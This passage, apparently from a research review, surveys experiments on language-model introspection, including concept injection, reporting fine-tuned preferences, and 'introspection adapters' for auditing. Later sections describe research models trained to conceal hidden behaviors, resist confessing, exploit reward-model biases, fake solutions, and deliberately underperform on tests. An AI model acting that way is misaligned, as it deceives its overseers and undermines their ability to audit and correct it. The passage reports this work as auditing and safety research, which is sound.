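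Lindsey thinks models describe their learned propensities, including the numerical decision weights that some fine-tuned models can report, partly through an introspective mechanism similar to those in his own experiments. He cites the finding that a single steering vector can produce both risky choices and accurate reports. But one vector can also do this by strengthening a general concept of risk. Whether models use a similar mechanism here depends on what his experiments show.

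### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's main method is concept injection. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's internal state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the model's internal state while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before it mentioned the concept, and then named it correctly.

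Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

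In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he added the "bread" vector to the model's state at the tokens before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word. Adding the vector after the answer did not have this effect. The model's report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. The effect of adding the vector was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, while detection of injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through, so the two kinds of report probably use different mechanisms.

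A model could pass the main test by recognizing the injected concept or merely by noticing that something is wrong. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, March 2026) separated the two possibilities by repeating the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of the injections but named the right concept in only 1% to 14% of trials. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

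The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be pleasant, concrete words. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without knowing what it is.

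Three more experiments support this conclusion. First, replacing the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word improved identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4. Second, stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer hardly changed detection, but it made Qwen mention the concept much less often when the injection was in later layers. The correct name therefore seems to come largely from the vector's continuing push toward the concept while the model writes. Third, wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

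The second experiment doesn't entirely rule out access to content. For injections between layers 20 and 40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about it must have lasted into the answer. Lederman and Mahowald respond to similar evidence from another group by arguing that information can persist in a model without being available to whatever produces the report.

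Their controls also complicate the detection result. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of the paper, and now call that analysis incomplete. Even at a layer and strength where reports about itself were clearly more frequent, an injected Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Some of the yes answers are therefore a side effect of the injection, although detection rates at those layers were still higher than the rates for any of these false claims.

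A model can also give a poor self-report even when it carries the relevant information. On trials where the models said they detected nothing, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this signal.

These injection experiments all test momentary states rather than learned dispositions. The vector is present for one conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new tendency becomes part of how the model normally works. Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections through a mismatch between their internal state and the one expected in that context. Such a detector would find little to flag in a model fine-tuned to always prefer risk, because that preference is normal for it.

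Fine-tuned models show nearly the opposite pattern. They can often name what they have learned, such as "risk" or "ring", when a question points them to it, but Shenoy and colleagues found that they rarely describe it when asked in general terms about unusual behavior. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to injections and say that other mechanisms may be more important for self-knowledge of preferences.

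## When accurate reports appear in training, and where preferences are stored

A fine-tuned preference develops over hundreds or thousands of training steps, so researchers can stop at several points and compare the model's behavior with its self-reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that take five numbers to describe, then asked the models to report those numbers. A question with only two answers, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety, would be too coarse for this comparison.

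### Random tastes for a hundred characters

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faces one kind of decision. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character's utility for an option x is

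U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range. The character always takes the option with the higher utility. The training data contained 50 choices per character and none of the weights.

In one prompt, the model imagines being Jason Bourne and chooses between two central vacuum systems. The attribute values in the table come from that prompt, but the weights and ranges are made up to show the calculation. The scaled difference is A's value minus B's, divided by the width of the range.

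| Attribute | A | B | Width of range | Scaled difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 600 | −0.55 | −60 | +32.9 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 20 | +0.15 | +100 | +15.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 6 | +0.33 | +30 | +10.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 40 | +0.35 | −80 | −28.0 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 10 | +0.20 | +10 | +2.0 |

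The contributions add up to 31.9, so Bourne takes system A. These weights mean he likes noise and dislikes suction, so a model that guessed his tastes from general knowledge about vacuum cleaners would get both wrong. Another character is just as likely to have the opposite tastes, so such guesses would not correlate with the weights on average. The choice shows only that A's total is higher, which would also be true under many other sets of weights, so a model can learn the weights only by combining many choices.

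After training, each model made 50 new choices per character. The researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted these choices. These estimates correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models saw ten more pairs of options per character and had to state how heavily they weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without giving their choice. These reports correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

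Fine-tuning had not instilled the weights perfectly, so the models' choices may still have partly reflected their original common sense, and guessing from common sense could have made their reports more accurate. To measure this effect, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models the same questions before fine-tuning. Those reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge can explain little of the later reports' accuracy.

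These reports are also hard to explain by self-simulation. If a model simulated its choice between the two vacuum systems, the result would be "A", which doesn't reveal the five weights. To report them, the model would also have to track how much each attribute contributed to the choice. It seems more likely that the reports draw on information the model has stored about the weights.

Reports improved when the researchers trained the models to give them. They fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people, about 0.80. This training never mentioned the tested characters, so everything the models knew about those characters' weights came from the earlier choices, and they had evidently learned more than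 their first reports showed.

The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, raising correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of access to internal states, because a model that picks a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean relies on common sense, and it can also use common sense to infer what probably influenced its choice.

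Plunkett and colleagues did not test how the models arrive at their reports, and they note that fine-tuning on choices might instill accurate reports as a side effect. Two of them later wrote *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, where they count their own experiment among those that leave a bypass possible. For example, the model could report a cached fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" without drawing on the preference that drives its choices. Researchers would have to look inside the model to rule this out, but OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-4o.

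### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

Atkinson and colleagues later moved the experiment to Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained a rank-8 adapter on every layer, again with 100 characters and five random weights for each. Every character then has three lists of five numbers: the target weights p, the weights p̂ estimated from the model's choices, and the weights p̃ that the model reports, averaged over 24 answers. Two correlations summarize how they relate:

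decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

Decision performance measures how well the model has learned to choose as the character would. Faithfulness measures how well the model's reports match its own choices, so a model that has learned the wrong weights can still score well on faithfulness if it reports those weights.

The two measures rose at different times in the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

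| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model's choices matched the target weights with a score of 0.82, so if it had reported those weights exactly, its faithfulness would also have been 0.82. Its actual faithfulness was 0.25, far too low for imprecise choices to explain. Over the next 2,000 steps, its choices improved a little and its reports improved a great deal, although the training data still consisted only of choices.

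Atkinson and colleagues compare this delay to grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. In grokking, however, the late improvement is on the task the network trains on, whereas here it is on a different task.

The delay depends on more than the task. Each training step used 32 choices, so Qwen3-32B had seen about 320 choices per character when its faithfulness was still 0.25. GPT-4o saw only 50 choices per character, three times each, and its reports already correlated with its choices at 0.54. The two models differ in too many ways to tell what caused the difference.

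### Smaller models, and reports with the wrong sign

Before any fine-tuning, every Qwen3 model except the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) described its choices better than chance, and larger models were more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. If so, the inference account explains why the reports matched the behavior, since the models could describe their choices without access to what caused them.

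After fine-tuning on random preferences, models of all sizes learned them and reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but their reports no longer described their choices. Only the 32B model began to recover its original level of faithfulness. The 4B and 8B models ended up with negative faithfulness scores, meaning they tended to report disliking the attributes they favored in their choices.

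A negative score is harder to explain than a score of zero. Because the target weights are random, a model that ignored its training and reported common sense should average about zero. Chance could shift that average slightly, with a standard error of about 0.09 given five weights for each of the 32 characters in this part of the study. Atkinson and colleagues describe the scores as noticeably negative and do not think chance explains them. If they are right, the smaller models' reports contain information about the learned preferences, but with the sign reversed. Neither a guess from general knowledge nor a correct cached description would produce that.

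Smaller models can report simpler things, such as the preference for risk that Bozoukov and colleagues trained into a 9-billion-parameter model. Risk is a single concept that the model already had, whereas the character task requires a model to connect each of 500 arbitrary numbers to a name and an attribute.

All these scores come from models that answer immediately. Atkinson and colleagues also tested the 32B model's checkpoints with reasoning switched on, which let the model write out intermediate steps before answering. Faithfulness then stayed fairly high throughout training, without the early collapse. The test covered only one training run, but it suggests that the checkpoint from step 1,000 had usable information about its preferences that it couldn't turn into a report in a single pass through the layers. Writing intermediate steps would help because the last layers' output becomes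 text that the first layers can process.

### Where the preference has to be

To locate the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from the 64-layer 32B model layer by layer, once starting from the first layer and once from the last. At each stage they measured how well the choices and the reports still matched the target weights. If a preference is stored around layer 40, the match should drop sharply when the removal reaches layer 40. They recorded the layer at which each match was halfway between its starting and final values. This halfway point came five to six layers earlier for the checkpoint from step 3,000 than for the checkpoint from step 1,000.

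This led Atkinson and colleagues to their storage-layer hypothesis. They propose that before fine-tuning begins, a model already has circuits at a certain depth for putting preferences into words. If training stores a preference in a later layer, the preference can still influence the choice between A and B, but the circuits that would report it have already run. Once training has moved the preference to an earlier layer, it can influence both the choice and the report. They do not claim to know why the preference moves.

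Research on ordinary facts had already found a similar pattern. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on two kinds of invented facts. After learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model had to say what language people speak in his city. This requires retrieving the new fact, that he lives in Tokyo, and then an old one, that people there speak Japanese. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of London, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge. This requires retrieving the old fact, that Tower Bridge is in London, before the new one.

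The researchers froze some layers during fine-tuning, which forced the model to store the new facts in the other layers. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 means the model always ranked it first.

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact needed first (language) | New fact needed second (mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
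| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could repeat the new facts perfectly wherever it stored them. But when it could store "Tokyo" only in the last eight layers, too few layers remained to get from Tokyo to Japanese. The mayor questions show that early storage isn't always better, because the model has to work out "London" before it can use the new fact. A report about Macbeth's condo preferences resembles the language question because the model must first retrieve the preference and then convert it into a number.

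Feng and colleagues also propose an explanation for how such circuits form, which the storage-layer hypothesis does not provide. They suggest that a model learns to draw on its stored facts when, during its original training, it meets consequences of facts it already knows. They tested this with made-up words, teaching a model that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger", with a different animal for each city. The model could later derive consequences from new facts if it had learned the "dax" facts before the "wug" consequences, or mixed with them. It did much worse if all the consequences came first. A model might learn to describe preferences in the same way, from text about people whose tastes it has already learned from their choices, though Feng and colleagues did not study preferences.

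Atkinson and colleagues then applied the freezing method to self-reports. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and cannot report its preferences faithfully when all of them are trainable. They trained it again with an adapter on only the first 5 to 35 layers, in steps of 5. With 10 or more trainable layers, the model still learned to choose well, scoring at least 0.75 on decision performance. Its reports were markedly more faithful with 10, 15 or 20 trainable layers than with more.

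An adapter on fewer layers has fewer parameters to train, and that alone might have improved the reports. So the researchers also froze the early layers and trained the late ones. Faithfulness was then near zero or negative, and never close to what training the early layers achieved. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the researchers chose where the preferences were stored and the reports changed with the location. The ablations only compare two checkpoints, which differ in many ways besides where they store preferences.

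The same experiment may explain the negative scores. A 14B model trained on all layers behaves like the full 4B and 8B models. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the 14B model represents the preferences twice, faithfully in early layers and unfaithfully in late layers. The smaller models might have only the late representation. This does not explain why a late representation would reverse the sign.

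Late storage may also explain why Gemma 3 12B was worse at naming hidden cities with adapters on all layers than with an adapter on one layer. Adapters on all layers can store the city so late that no later layer can use it. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting.

Atkinson and colleagues also tried 15 training configurations on Gemma 4, a different model family, in sizes E4B and 31B. Some of the 31B runs reached a decision performance of at least 0.9 and a faithfulness of at least 0.8. In every other run that learned to choose well, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower, so it looks as though training finds one of two solutions and rarely anything in between. In Qwen3-32B, accurate reports had appeared late in training, but in Gemma 4 reports either improved together with the choices or stayed poor. The comparison between a faithful 31B adapter and an unfaithful one was still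 consistent with the hypothesis, because the faithful adapter again stored its preferences in earlier layers.

### Comparing the weights behind choices and reports

Early storage would let choices and reports use the same representation, but it doesn't guarantee that they do. Atkinson and colleagues therefore measured how far the two tasks depend on the same parts of an adapter. They wanted a measure that would work even if nobody could check or understand the reports.

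The researchers began by making pairs of models that choose equally well but differ in how faithfully they report. They froze the two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B to use as backbones and trained a tiny rank-2 adapter on each for 24 steps, using the choices of one new character. The two adapters in a pair shared the same character, data, settings and starting values, and differed only in their backbone. Because the backbone can already do the task, the adapter should contain little besides the new character's preferences.

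The researchers kept a pair only if both models scored at least 0.9 on decision performance and gave at least 90% of their reports in the right format. The model on the early backbone also had to score below 0.3 on faithfulness, and the model on the late backbone had to score above 0.9. That left 32 pairs.

Next they scored each part of each adapter by attribution patching, which estimates how much a component contributes to an output. They turned the adapter up from off to on in seven steps. Let β be the adapter's strength, from 0 to 1, and let L(β) be the distance between the model's answer probabilities at that strength and at full strength. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.) For choices, L looks only at the letter A or B, and for reports only at the digits and signs of the numbers. If δ is one of the values that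 the adapter adds to the model's activations, its score is

a = average over the seven steps of δ · ∂L/∂δ

summed over all the tokens in the prompt. A strongly negative score means that this value did a lot to bring the model to its final answer. The researchers averaged the scores over 50 prompts for each task and collected them into two long vectors, one for choices and one for reports. The attribution similarity is the cosine between these vectors:

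attribution similarity = cos(a_choice, a_report)

Suppose an adapter had three parts, whose importance scores were (4, 1, 0) for choices and (3, 2, 0) for reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores would be 0.94. If choices relied mostly on the last part instead, with scores of (0, 1, 4), the similarity would fall to 0.13.

The faithful models had an average similarity of 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). The selection of pairs hardly affected this difference, which was 0.21 for ten randomly chosen pairs without any of the filters. The number of steps in which the researchers turned up the adapter had a larger effect. The difference was 0.10 or less with one to three steps, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four or more.

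Summing the scores within each layer shows that layer 38 mattered most for both choices and reports in the faithful models. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 still mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices. The groups therefore differed in where choices got their information, while reporting depended on the same depth in both, as one would expect if the reporting circuits existed beforehand.

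The measure is a weak detector for individual models. Scores varied more among the faithful models (standard deviation 0.26) than among the unfaithful ones (0.10). If both distributions were normal, a randomly chosen faithful model would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues say that the method separates groups, and that a low score is not strong evidence against a report. They add that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is right but not grounded. If so, some of the overlap between the groups would reflect a real property of the models rather than an error in the measure.

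They treat a high score as sufficient evidence that a report is faithful. This seems too strong, because the scores measure which parts of the adapter matter, not whether the model uses them correctly. A model could draw on the right representation but reverse its sign, as the 4B and 8B models may do. Computing attribution similarity for those models would be a good test.

The comparison is also weak because all the faithful models share one backbone and all the unfaithful ones share the other, so the difference in similarity could reflect some effect of 2,000 extra training steps that is unrelated to the reports. To address this, Atkinson and colleagues looked within the early backbone alone, where reports were much more faithful for some of the 100 characters than for others. Characters with more faithful reports tended to have higher attribution similarity, but the correlation was only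 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. They call this "a sign of life", which may overstate it, since reports about a character whose random tastes happened to resemble common sense could be accurate without any access to the preference.

### Running one task on the other's weights

Attribution scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by intervening on the adapters. The tiny adapter changes seven matrices in each of the 64 layers, or 448 in total. The researchers ranked these by their importance for one task, say choosing, then switched on only the top k and left the rest off. They ran this partial adapter on the other task, reporting, and calculated how much of the full adapter's effect came back:

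recovered fraction = 1 − D(full, top k)/D(full, backbone alone)

where D is the same distance between answer probabilities as before. If the top k matrices for choosing are enough to reproduce the reports, D(full, top k) is 0 and the fraction is 1. If they contribute nothing to the reports, the partial adapter behaves like the bare backbone and the fraction is 0.

Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same fraction. The matrices that matter most for a faithful model's choices are therefore mostly the ones that produce its reports, and vice versa. The shared account predicts this result, which is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it comes from changing the model.

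Some of that advantage may have another source. Matrices picked at random also recovered more in faithful models than in unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues take this as further evidence of sharing, but it could also mean that the faithful adapters spread their effect over many matrices, so that any handful recovers part of it.

The test also can't separate effects within a single matrix. A rank-2 adapter can write two directions at each place, and one could affect choices while the other affects reports. Switching the matrix on would then restore both effects even though they had separate representations, much as injecting the learned vector did in the two-axis example. The directions that Kocielnik and colleagues found for choices and for reports could both have been in the same layers. To rule this out, researchers would have to look for single directions within layer 38 and remove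 them one at a time. They could also transplant the part of the state that carries one character's preference into a report about another character. If the report is grounded, it should then attribute the first character's preference to the second.

### Whose preferences the model reports

In this setting, a self-report is an answer to a prompt such as "Imagine you are Prometheus. Which hotel would you prefer to stay at?" The model is told to report how heavily it weighted each attribute, but the preferences belong to a fictitious character. A model could store Prometheus's liking for quiet hotels the way OLMo-7b stored John Doe's home city, so the report would be knowledge about Prometheus. The report could still be grounded, since the same stored knowledge could produce the choices, but it would provide little evidence about how a model describes its own tendencies.

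A preference for risk could be harder to report because it has no name, like the functions without codenames in *Connecting the Dots*.

The preferences are also unusually simple. Each is a weighted sum of five attributes, and the filters removed any adapter whose choices departed much from such a sum, so the researchers have a correct answer to check reports against. No list of five numbers would correctly describe a tendency to defer to users or to write insecure code, and a report of such a tendency could be partly right in ways that a correlation doesn't capture.

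The 32B model wasn't typical either. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings and kept the run with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. The result shows that accurate reports can emerge from training on choices alone, but not how often they do, because they chose the run partly for its accurate reports.

### Separate at first, shared later

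With these reservations, the results could reconcile the shared and parallel accounts, because each may describe a different stage of training. Early on, Qwen3-32B had learned to make choices using late layers, while its reports depended mainly on earlier layers and had little to do with its choices. The parallel account fits this stage, and so does the inference account if the reports came from common sense. By step 3,000, the choices and reports depended on largely the same weights, as the shared account predicts.

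The shared account can explain the rise in faithfulness from 0.25 to 0.83 without an extra training signal. Once the preference used for choices is stored early enough in the network, existing reporting circuits can read it. To explain the same rise, the parallel account would need training to have slowly built a second, accurate representation for reports. But the training rewarded only correct choices, and nothing in it would make a separate representation more faithful.

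This would also help explain why Wang and colleagues and Kocielnik and colleagues reached such different conclusions. Wang and colleagues put their adapters and vectors into one layer near the middle of the model, so whatever the model learned about risk was available to all the later layers from the start. Kocielnik and colleagues steered models before any such training, so if the link between choices and reports forms during training, they tested the models before it had formed. If so, steering vectors built at early checkpoints of a single fine-tuning run should change only choices, and vectors built at later checkpoints should change reports as well.

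Models do not always move from separate to shared machinery. Qwen3-14B never reached the shared stage when all its layers were trainable, although it did much better when the researchers confined the adapter to early layers. In the Gemma 4 runs, accurate reports either appeared with accurate choices or never appeared, and decision performance above 0.9 did not indicate which had happened.

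## Adapters that make models report hidden behavior

A fine-tuned model that doesn't report its new behavior may still contain the information needed to describe it. Researchers train a second LoRA adapter to draw out this information and attach it to the fine-tuned model only when they question it. With the adapter attached, some models describe behaviors that they otherwise omit or deny. The adapter may help the model report knowledge it already had, or it may add new machinery that turns the traces of fine-tuning into sentences. If it adds new machinery, its success would tell us little about how models describe themselves without an adapter.

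Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an early adapter of this kind and pointed out that both descriptions fit the same network. If M is the original model, δ the change that fine-tuning makes to its weights and A the reporting adapter, then

(M + A) + δ = (M + δ) + A

Let M be the original model, δ the weight change from fine-tuning, and A the adapter. The sum can be grouped in two ways, (M + A) + δ = (M + δ) + A. On the left, M + A is an interpreter and δ is the change it interprets. On the right, M + δ is the fine-tuned model and A helps it describe itself. Both sides have the same weights and give the same answers, so evidence for either reading has to come from how much A must learn and how it fails.

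### Describing a change in the weights

For their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues first trained a rank-1 adapter for each of 4,760 topics. Each adapter makes a model work the topic into its answers, but only when the prompt begins with a secret three-digit code. One model, for example, compares language models to NBA stars when given the right code but answers normally when given a wrong one. The researchers then trained a single reporting adapter on 4,660 of these models to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

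A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.21 without the reporting adapter and 4.76 with it. For comparison, the researchers put the secret code in front of 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic from the answers. This method scored 4.73. The adapter therefore revealed the topic without the code about as well as an observer could infer it using the code.

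Goel and colleagues also trained a version of the adapter to name the trigger code itself, but it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that naming a trigger requires working back from the trigger detector to the input that activates it, whereas naming a topic only requires setting off some version of the behavior. If so, the adapter might get a model to name basketball just by activating its habit of bringing up basketball. That report would be grounded in the behavior, but it would not necessarily show that the model knows about its habit.

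The topic adapter also barely worked on other kinds of fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues trained a second set of models on invented news stories, and a second adapter scored 4.22 at summarizing those stories as headlines. On the same models, the topic adapter scored 1.25, compared with 1.00 without any adapter. These stories also had topics, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, so an adapter that helped models report what they had learned in general should have identified them more often. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor result to narrow training data, since each adapter was trained to answer only one question.

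### One adapter for hundreds of models

In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues published a broader version, the introspection adapter. They fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories. One model mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and a third always picks the cheapest home. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and they trained the main adapter on six of the eight categories.

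Each fine-tuned model consists of the original M and its own frozen adapter Δᵢ. The researchers wrote a first-person description y of each model's behavior and trained one shared adapter A to minimize

L(A) = −average of log P(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

over all the models and many general questions x, such as whether the model has any peculiarities. Training changes only A. Since the same question has a different right answer for each model, A can do well only if its output depends on Δᵢ.

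The researchers added a second stage of training to reduce made-up reports. They collected the adapter's reports on models they had held back, and a language model scored each report from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair.

Accuracy improved when the adapter was trained on more categories of behavior and when the model was larger. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy on new behaviors from the training categories rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. With the same training categories, it rose from 37.7% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 77.3% in the 14B model, although size had made no difference without the adapter. Larger models may contain more information about their own behaviors that they can't report without an adapter, or it may just be easier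 to train an adapter that makes them put such information into words.

### Models trained not to confess

The hardest test of these adapters uses models that have learned not to disclose their hidden behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious AI system. The versions cover 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

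To instill each behavior, the researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate it and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One used only answers from which a language model had removed the confession. The other also penalized the original confessions, and the resulting models confessed less often.

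Before this last stage, the models often admitted their behavior when asked, and Sheshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were aware of it. This inference is weak for the models trained on documents, because their admissions might only repeat the documents. The models trained on conversations are a better test, and they admitted their behavior less often.

In tests of auditing tools, an AI investigator questions each model and submits ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has the model continue many raw text openings outside the chat format, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point. With ordinary chat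 alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Another model had been trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scores its answers. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of the biases with the adapter and two without it. The adapter never got it to report the aim of exploiting them, which was to get high scores.

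These results fit the idea that the adapter releases knowledge the model already has. The models would report their behaviors before the researchers trained them not to, and the adapter may only have undone that training. But an adapter that translates traces of the behavior into a report could also succeed, because training a model not to report a behavior doesn't remove those traces.

### How little the adapter has to add

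The best evidence for latent knowledge comes from replacing the adapter with a single trained vector. Shenoy and colleagues did this on Qwen3-14B, adding the vector to the residual stream at layer 20. With the vector, the models reported their behavior 2.38 times as often as they did without it. The vector is the same for every model and every text, so it can't contain a description of any particular behavior, and the fine-tuned model has to supply that part of the answer.

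A rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers. Single-layer adapters worked best near the middle of the network and less well in later layers, which fits the finding that a preference has to be stored early enough for reporting circuits to use it. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has, and suggest that it steers the model into an "introspection mode".

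The information a small adapter releases may not be self-knowledge, even though the adapter can't contain much machinery. Other rank-1 adapters can instill a whole behavior. The vector here may only stop the model from giving its stock answer about being a helpful assistant and make it name something odd instead. A model trained to mention tidal pools everywhere would then probably name tidal pools. The improvement also starts from a low base. If the unaided rate was below 10%, as it was in the test of model sizes, 2.38 times that rate is still below 24%.

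Shenoy and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for information the model didn't state, using a model trained to add a safety warning to every sentence. When the model answered a question about itself without the reporting adapter, words related to the warnings scored highly in some middle layers but faded before the last layers. With the adapter attached, they still scored highly in the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their injection experiments. Shenoy and colleagues analyzed only one behavior this way, so it isn't clear how common the pattern is.

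Another experiment tested whether the adapter can report more than a recent change in the weights. The researchers took two AuditBench models that never confessed and trained a new introspection adapter for each. They fine-tuned copies of each model to have other behaviors and trained the adapter to report only those. Every copy still had the original hidden behavior, but none of the correct answers used in training mentioned it.

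| Hidden behavior | No adapter | Present throughout the adapter's training | Added after the adapter's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two AuditBench behaviors | 0% | 8% and 10% | 22% and 26% |

An adapter that had only learned to detect differences from its starting model should have missed the original behavior, because the starting model already had it. Training also discouraged reports of that behavior, since they were never the right answer. The rates still stayed above zero, which is good evidence that the adapter had learned something broader. However, the comparison lacks a control, because the 0% comes from models without an adapter. A fairer baseline would attach the same adapter to a model that lacks the behavior and count how often that model claims to have it.

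### Reports of behaviors the model doesn't have

Such a baseline matters because introspection adapters often produce false reports. They tend to make a model report behaviors from the adapter's training set even when the model has none of them. Shenoy and colleagues say this happens most when they attach the adapter to the original model. They do not claim that the adapters achieve introspection in the strict sense that Binder and colleagues defined.

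The adapter's training also affects the wording of reports that are partly right. Two models from the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers claimed some deliberate underperformance, versus 15.8% of answers from comparable models without this behavior. But the answers were typically of the form "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which copies the training examples and gets the details wrong. An adapter that picked up the behavior but could describe it only in phrases from its training would make this kind of error.

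The mix of training categories also matters. Adding 100 harmless models to the adapter's training cut correct reports on the AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The AuditBench models were unchanged, so the added training probably changed which answers the adapter gives by default.

More training may reduce these errors. Shenoy and colleagues trained another adapter to also answer yes-or-no questions, including whether the model has a particular behavior. It answered more than 90% of these correctly, so the fine-tuned models contain enough information to reject many false claims.

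In July 2026, Taras Kutsyk and Bartosz Zieliński reported an even clearer sign of translation in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They tested the released introspection adapter on models that slip French phrases into their replies. The adapter revealed the behavior on every prompt when the model had the same kind of LoRA adapter as Shenoy and colleagues' models, but on only 10% of prompts after they retrained the model on the same behavior with a higher-rank adapter and a larger scaling number. The retrained model had learned the behavior too, so the introspection adapter seems to depend on how fine-tuning encodes a behavior in the weights.

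That dependence isn't universal. Goel and colleagues' topic adapter was trained only on rank-1 weight changes but did about as well on rank-64 ones. On models whose weights had all been fine-tuned, its score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B but stayed at 4.58 for Gemma3-4B.

### Making the behavior active during the report

Kutsyk and Zieliński designed the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR) to avoid relying on similar training models. They train a new reporting adapter for each model they audit, which requires that model's fine-tuning data. They assume that the learned behavior corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that this direction has little influence when someone asks the model about itself. The adapter is meant to make the direction active when the model answers such questions.

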